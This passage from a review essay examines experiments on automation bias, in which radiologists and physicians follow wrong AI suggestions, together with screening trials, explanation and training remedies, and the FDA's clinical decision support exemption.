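The best-known of these experiments comes from Cologne. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 or 2 means a normal or harmless finding and 4 or 5 means suspected cancer. Doctors use the rating to choose between routine screening, an early follow-up and a biopsy.

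The researchers, not an AI system, chose the suggestions, making them right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten served to make the system credible. A system that errs in 30% of cases, as this one did in the last 40, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so a careful radiologist could reasonably have concluded from the first ten that this one erred less often. The experiment therefore tests oversight by people whom the researchers had led to misjudge the system.

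When the AI's suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high, an error that in practice can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

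It is unclear how much of this came from the false first impression, because every reader started with the same ten correct suggestions. A group that knew the real error rate might have done much better or only slightly better.

### From catch rates to total errors

The share of correct ratings after a wrong suggestion can approximate the catch rate, and the share of incorrect ratings after a right suggestion can approximate the false override rate. The last two columns below come from using these rates in the formula for the final error rate.

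| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Final error rate if the AI errs in 30% of cases | Final error rate if it errs in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% | 22% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% | 20% |

The very experienced readers catch 45.5% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 17.7% of its correct outputs. If the AI errs in 30% of cases, their review lowers the error rate slightly, to 28.7%. If it errs in 5%, their review raises the rate to 19.5%, almost four times the AI's own. Even if they caught every error in that second case, the rate would still be higher than the AI's own because they override so many correct outputs.

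These figures are only an illustration. Competent radiologists can differ by a category on the BI-RADS scale, so many of the "spoiled" ratings may be ordinary disagreement with little effect on the patient. The researchers invented the wrong suggestions, and radiologists may be better or worse at catching a real system's errors. The catch rate of 45.5% might fall if errors were rarer. Nobody in the study read the mammograms without suggestions. If the 12 misleading cases were unusually hard, the radiologists might have rated some of them wrongly on their own.

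*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports similar figures from a larger experiment. In it, 92 radiologists rated each breast in 15 examinations, with 8 of the 30 AI suggestions wrong. They were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Overall, 36% of their ratings were wrong, compared with 27% of the suggestions, so the results were less accurate after review than before. The study shares most of the Cologne study's weaknesses, including that the AI was simulated and no group was randomly assigned to work without it. More than half of the participants also read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so many were not specialists.

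### How far experience protects

Experience helped the Cologne readers, but even the best of them misread more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experts did better in a study of brain scans.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On half of the scans, commercial software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Before the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists five cases in which the software was right, partly to build trust in it.

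Without the marks, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely marked spot was not an aneurysm. With the marks, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The middle group was certain in 18 readings without the marks and 14 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

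Three experts are too few to show that experts are immune to wrong AI suggestions. These errors may also have been easier to catch than a wrong BI-RADS category, because a reader can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel, while a category alone does not show the reader where to look.

The marks also helped the novices, who found every real aneurysm with the software but only 69% without it. Many of the nine readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. The researchers had selected the scans to study false alarms, so the results do not show whether that assumption was safe.

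A study of trainees found a similar split by experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents chose correctly in about 90% of cases either way. They also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, giving them a median rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. But the test was easier than reading mammograms, because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and the case notes described the findings in words. A trained reader could therefore spot the contradiction without interpreting an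 image.

Recognising an error does not always protect the patient. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. The patient would then have another scan even though the radiologist had judged the software to be wrong. Dratsch has suggested that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The two radiologists' remarks suggest that accountability could have the opposite effect if disagreeing with the software seems legally riskier than following it.

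### Sceptical readers and warned readers

An experiment with chest X-rays gives reason to doubt that scepticism is the remedy when readers trust AI too much. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in emergency or internal medicine to diagnose eight cases with written advice. Human experts prepared all the advice, and each participant received wrong advice in two cases. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

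The instructions in both versions described the adviser's record as "on par with experts in the field". Elnaeem (2026) writes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that the readers had been warned the system was unreliable, but the original instructions implied the opposite. The experiment therefore cannot show how people treat advice they know to be poor.

A low opinion of AI may not change how a radiologist responds to its advice. The radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it was labeled as AI advice, but wrong advice harmed their diagnoses about as much under either label. About 28% of them gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% resisted the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% resisted both times. Gaube and colleagues caution that the difference in ratings may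 have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought.

The experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues comes closer to testing a warning. One group first watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI, while other groups watched a favourable video, a mixed one or none. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly, but with 92 radiologists spread over seven groups in the whole project, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The warning was also general, and did not tell the radiologists that about a quarter of the suggestions would be wrong or which kinds of case to check. In the AI Act's terms, the video provided some AI literacy but no knowledge of the particular system.

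A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant benefit from heatmaps, although a radiologist had drawn the ones they tested by hand. A later study in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, had a better result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, and in 17.8% with heatmaps.

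That improvement may not carry over to ordinary practice. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds on the same images, so familiarity with the images may explain part of the improvement. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original output, the radiologists may also have noticed that they didn't match the altered recommendation. They wouldn't have that clue with a genuine AI error, because the heatmap would match the error.

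The Milan study also bears on a remedy that Ben Green considered promising, in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. It made little difference in this study: when the radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's advice, they still changed a correct first impression to match wrong advice in 33.9% of the altered cases. The study had only six readers, but it suggests that a first reading protects against wrong advice only if reviewers are willing to keep their judgment when the AI disagrees.

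### Cancers that the AI does not mark

Radiologists can question a wrong suggestion, but when the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts them to look again. Two studies of real products measured how radiologists performed with and without the software.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 by a team led from the University of Nottingham. Ten British breast screening readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Unlike the Cologne experiment, this comparison shows that the readers could find most of these cancers without help. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations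 per second on the cancers the AI had missed when the readers used the AI.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The tool displayed a score for each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that would otherwise have worried them. In one healthy woman's images, the tool marked three areas with scores of 35% or less, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two with the AI.

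AI's influence on radiologists' attention can be useful when the AI is right. RSNA reports that 12 radiologists in an experiment looked longer at areas with actual lesions and detected cancer more accurately when they had AI support.

In the second study with a real product, a screening team improved in some ways and got worse in others. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the study, worked as a screening team. Each examination had two readings, and the team discussed any that looked suspicious.

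| | Missed cancers | Healthy women recalled | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 72 | 124 | 196 |
| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 53 | 148 |
| AI alone | 118 | 15 | 133 |

With the AI, the team found 16 cancers that it had missed without the AI, but missed 39 that it had found, a net increase of 23 missed cancers. The team made fewer errors in total because it recalled far fewer healthy women, but a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall.

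Part of the explanation is how the researchers set the AI's threshold for flagging an examination. They matched it to the performance of radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In a set where half of the women have cancer, an examination that the AI does not flag is much more likely to contain a cancer than it would be in ordinary screening. A reader who knew this, and not only that the product was accurate, would give a negative result less weight.

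### The Swedish screening trial

These experiments took place outside routine care, and most included far more AI errors than a screening programme would encounter. The largest test in routine screening, the MASAI trial in Sweden, had a much more favourable result. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination. Gommers and colleagues published the completed results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

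Sánchez reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These results are much stronger evidence about patient care than any of the reading experiments, because they come from ordinary screening with real consequences.

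The higher detection figure needs careful interpretation because sensitivity in this trial compares the cancers found at screening with those that came to light before the next screening. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining additional cancers might have come to light at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

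Even if every additional detection benefited a patient, the result would not show that radiologists catch the AI's errors. A good system is right most of the time, so even readers who follow it too readily will usually benefit. In a smaller study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents reassess their own mammogram ratings with a commercial AI. The residents changed only 9.7% of their ratings, but the share of suspicious cases on which they agreed with experts rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the images again, since no group reassessed them without the AI.

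Programmes with the same overall sensitivity can also have very different catch rates. For example, two screening programmes might each include 1,000 women who have cancer. In the first, the AI marks 780 of the cancers, and the radiologists confirm 770 of those and find 35 of the 220 that it missed. In the second, the AI marks 700, and the radiologists confirm 690 and find 115 of the 300 that it missed. Both programmes detect 805 cancers, or 80.5%, but the radiologists catch 16% of the AI's misses in the first and 38% in the second. To tell which of these the Swedish programme resembles, researchers would have to count how many of the cancers that the AI missed were found by the radiologists.

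The difference would matter if the AI got worse, for example after a software update or a change of scanner. If it missed another 100 cancers in each programme and the radiologists worked as before, the first programme would detect about 83 fewer cancers and the second about 60 fewer.

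## Physicians given explanations or AI training

If doctors miss an AI system's errors because they misunderstand it, a hospital can explain individual outputs to them, train them in AI generally, or tell them where that system tends to fail. Experiments have tested all three remedies. Where the remedies helped, people seem to have gained largely by making better use of correct advice. There is much less evidence that they caught more of the wrong advice.

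### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues biased an AI model to test whether explanations would reveal the bias. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

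The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI and were 73% accurate. In six more cases, they also saw a model's rating of how likely each disease was. The model was reasonably accurate in three and biased in the other three. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, picked at random, also saw a heatmap of the X-ray.

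| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the original loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

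With the biased model, the heatmaps highlighted features of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told MDedge that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the output. To discover the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the lungs, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. This is difficult for someone who does not know that AI can be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know this. These participants may have taken a highlighted bone for a quirk of the display.

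To use the explanation, the clinicians therefore already needed some of the knowledge of the system that it was meant to provide. Radiologists might have done better, since they know more about X-rays than most of these clinicians. The study had no randomly chosen group that was told about demographic bias, so it cannot show whether that knowledge would have made the heatmaps useful.

### Explanations in words

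A chatbot can give its reasons in sentences, which should be easier to understand. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

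| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

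Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of their advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that allowed for this. It had no significant advantage in another analysis, limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. However, that analysis left out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

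The result for the ranked list is surprising, because one might expect seeing alternatives to encourage doubt. Some of the difference may come from the cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, against four or five in the other formats, and the additional cases may have been harder for radiologists too.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that showing people alternative answers did little to protect them from wrong advice. When participants saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence, 61% adopted its suggestion even when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion chose the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

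*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' scores on a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This is the right measure for judging total errors, but it can improve even if clinicians reject no more of the incorrect recommendations.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Most of Jabbour's participants did not know a basic fact about AI that a course could have taught them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken such a course. Their 20 hours of AI-literacy training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

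The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half received unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

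Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores average all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about twice as large. Reading the advice was also optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

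These results show that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group, so we don't know how many points the doctors would have lost without the course.

An earlier trial in Pakistan appears at first to show a large benefit from training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. A similar American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did not select physicians for AI training and found almost no benefit from the model. Physicians in that trial scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

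This difference may not be due to the training, because physicians who had the model scored about the same in both countries. The trials differ mainly in the scores of physicians without the model, which were far lower in Pakistan and left more room for improvement. The Pakistani trial had no untrained group either.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who had AI training and could consult it. The physicians must have rejected some good advice or never looked at it. A course in critical evaluation could make that problem worse if it teaches doctors to be a little more doubtful of all the model's advice.

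Even a person who notices the AI's influence may not know whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the others did.

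Literacy may still improve other parts of an overseer's work. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* reports a survey at one Romanian centre, where nurses who knew more about the law on AI were more likely to follow the procedures for using a warning system. The survey cannot show that this knowledge caused them to follow the procedures, and a nurse can follow every procedure without catching an error. None of these studies shows that general literacy of the kind in Article 4 of the AI Act raises the catch rate.

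### Whether the problem is specific to AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to Qazi's trial by arguing that any wrong information lowers doctors' scores. If they are right, a misleading referral letter might have lowered the scores just as much, and the trial would provide little evidence about AI.

This objection has good support. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI system. Qazi's trial had no group that worked without advice, so its 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so the gap does not measure a special tendency to trust machines.

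In the trial reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and showed the doctor likely diagnoses, short reasons and questions to ask. In the others, it produced diagnoses in the background without showing them to the doctor.

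When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have occurred anyway, because the same features of a difficult case misled both the doctor and the software. Studies that count how often people agree with a wrong output, without comparing them to people who cannot see it, are likely to overstate its influence.

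The assistant also helped the doctors diagnose cases correctly. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore weakens the case for calling Qazi's result automation bias, but it does not make human oversight look any safer. If a hospital relies on doctors to correct wrong outputs, their failure to do so matters whatever its psychological cause. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. If people are vulnerable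 to wrong information of every kind, a course about AI is even less likely to protect them.

Unlike a careless colleague, an AI system can repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it. But the provider can test it beforehand and find out where it tends to fail, which can help prevent such mistakes.

### Warnings from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested on-screen warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone received wrong advice in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

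The signal came from three language models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which each rated their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Better-written reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the score depends heavily on the final diagnosis. The best final diagnosis earns 18 points, while each correct supporting finding earns one, according to the trial's listing on Syfrah (2026).

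The comparison group in the earlier trial saw only unaltered advice, while both groups in the new trial saw errors. ChatGPT had also changed between the trials. Because of these differences, we can't conclude that the warnings recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

The physicians received two kinds of help. ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests described the system as a whole, so it could not show which three recommendations were wrong. It may even have misled physicians, since half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors. The coloured signal applied to individual recommendations, so it probably did more to help physicians decide which ones to check.

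That makes the signal more like a second opinion than an improvement in understanding. A doctor who knew nothing about language models could have benefited by rechecking every case marked red. To separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the signal, researchers would need to give some physicians only the figure and others only the signal. They could then remove both and test whether any of the physicians had become better at spotting errors.

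A second opinion may still be worth having, and a hospital could find it easier to provide one than to change how its doctors think. But the doctor then depends on the signal as well as the advice, and a green light could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. The trial may also have made the signal look more reliable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1, which produced the advice, was also one of the three models that rated it. It could recognise errors that the researchers had inserted, but it might give its own mistakes much higher ratings.

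### Teaching people where one system fails

General training does not cover a particular system's weaknesses, and doctors may not learn them on the job either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told the physicians whether anyone had tested the system, and suspect the physicians assumed it was validated and free of errors.

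In two earlier experiments, researchers tried to supply the missing knowledge directly, though to online workers instead of physicians. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some saw suggestions from a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of each person's 30 items, but only 40% and 20% accurate on two groups of five. A third set of participants saw the suggestions and, on items in those two groups, a warning, for example that the model was only 20% accurate for this type of item.

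On reviews and birds, people given the warnings did better than people who worked alone. They did no better on satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90% accuracy. But the AI had six weak spots across the three tasks, and people were significantly more accurate with the warnings than with the AI's suggestions alone in only one, a pair of similar woodpeckers. Most participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they stopped trusting the AI. Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the remaining benefit to people relying more on the AI for items without warnings.

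The fake-review task shows that acting on accurate knowledge can be hard. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed every suggestion in the group where the AI was least accurate would have been right 80% of the time. Participants could have done this by taking the warning literally, without knowing anything about hotels. Yet the warnings made no significant difference to their accuracy in that group.

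Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to look for types of case in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and to describe each type in words. Participants learned these descriptions in a short course before they started work. The main task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

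| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights |
|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% |
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People with AI | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after the course | 82.6% |

This is one of the better results for any form of instruction, because people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Participants who did not take the course had also seen a summary of the AI's performance, so general figures were not enough to produce this gain. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since a similar course based on another method produced 80.4%. Participants who took the main course also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases versus 16.5%.

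The same approach did not help people answer multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. They were right 75.0% of the time without the course and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations already showed some of its uncertainty, and that people had much less relevant knowledge than the model.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) repeated the question-answering study with a different measure. They asked 20 participants to judge whether to use the AI for each question, without having to answer it. After the course, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the model's failures. This suggests that the original participants might have learned something about the model that their final answers did not show, because they could not answer the questions without its help.

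The new result is encouraging, but participants judged the same 20 questions before and after the course, and there was no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. Participants also became worse at anticipating failures in some subjects. For moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% before the course to 12% after it, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit the questions.

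Stringham and colleagues blame part of the earlier failure on the original software, which did not describe known weak spots very accurately. Asking a language model to summarise the errors usually worked better. But even an accurate list can go out of date when the provider changes the model. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five types of question, while the newer GPT-4o was wrong that often on only one. Overseers who kept using the old list after such an update could reject answers that were now mostly right.

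## Hospital warning systems and the US rule on independent review

Explanations and general training did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice in these experiments. US law still exempts some medical software from regulation as a device on the ground that clinicians can review the reasons for its advice. Regulators read the exemption as excluding alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis alarms are still a good test of the exemption's main assumption, because outside researchers have measured how often the alarms are wrong, and nurses have described what happened when they disagreed with one.

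### The four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria in the statute. Software must meet all of them:

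1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and the intention is not that the professional rely primarily on them.

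Software that analyzes mammograms or chest X-rays fails Criterion 1, so the exemption mainly concerns tools that work from written records and test results. The FDA counts nurses as well as doctors as health professionals.

Criterion 4 relies on the clinician's understanding as the safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds human oversight to the other requirements for a high-risk system, whereas the American rule treats the prospect of human review as a reason to lift the device requirements altogether.

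### What a developer has to show

To satisfy Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the input data it needs and why they matter;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

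A clinician who absorbed all this information would know far more about the system than the Dutch civil servant did. But the evidence concerns the software, and nobody has to show that clinicians have read or understood the information. The guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach that enables independent review. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test could show that nurses can find and follow the information, but it would measure the catch rate only if the developer included wrong recommendations and counted how many the nurses rejected. The criteria also do not require hospitals to train staff.

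The rule makes most sense for software whose reasoning a clinician can retrace. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, includes an example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure by applying published guidelines. The software identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match them and reports missing data, so a doctor can check the list against the guidelines.

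In another example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases uses the written mammogram report to suggest follow-up options. The FDA considers this software a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or what drove the recommendation. Even with full disclosure, the doctor could not retrace the algorithm's reasoning as easily as a guideline's, and would have to decide how far to trust the results of the algorithm's testing.

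### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) was its first final guidance on the exemption. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The comparison below uses a transcript of the 2022 text, Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, and a legal analysis of the changes, Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

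| Feature | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails Criterion 3 | The FDA will not enforce device rules for some scores |
| Support for urgent decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
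| Account of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, at a level of detail suited to the user |

The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It therefore will not regulate some software that predicts future heart problems from familiar measurements, but it will regulate a version that predicts them for the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation by Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists sepsis alarms among the products that remain devices. The agency had also classed sepsis prediction tools as devices in 2022, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

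BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected to the 2022 version because Congress had not written a condition about urgent decisions into the statute. The revision arguably gives the condition a stronger legal basis by tying it only to Criterion 4, since someone without time cannot review anything independently.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger found the 2022 requirements almost impossible to meet and welcome the lighter disclosure, but they also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They point out that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

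The evidence better supports the FDA's deletion of its 2022 statement that automation bias may be more likely with a single output than with a list of options. Spitzer and colleagues found that when GPT-4's diagnoses were wrong, radiologists showed more automation bias with a list than with a single output, although the list group may have faced harder errors. The FDA still accepts ranked lists under Criterion 3, so this result also counts against part of the current guidance.

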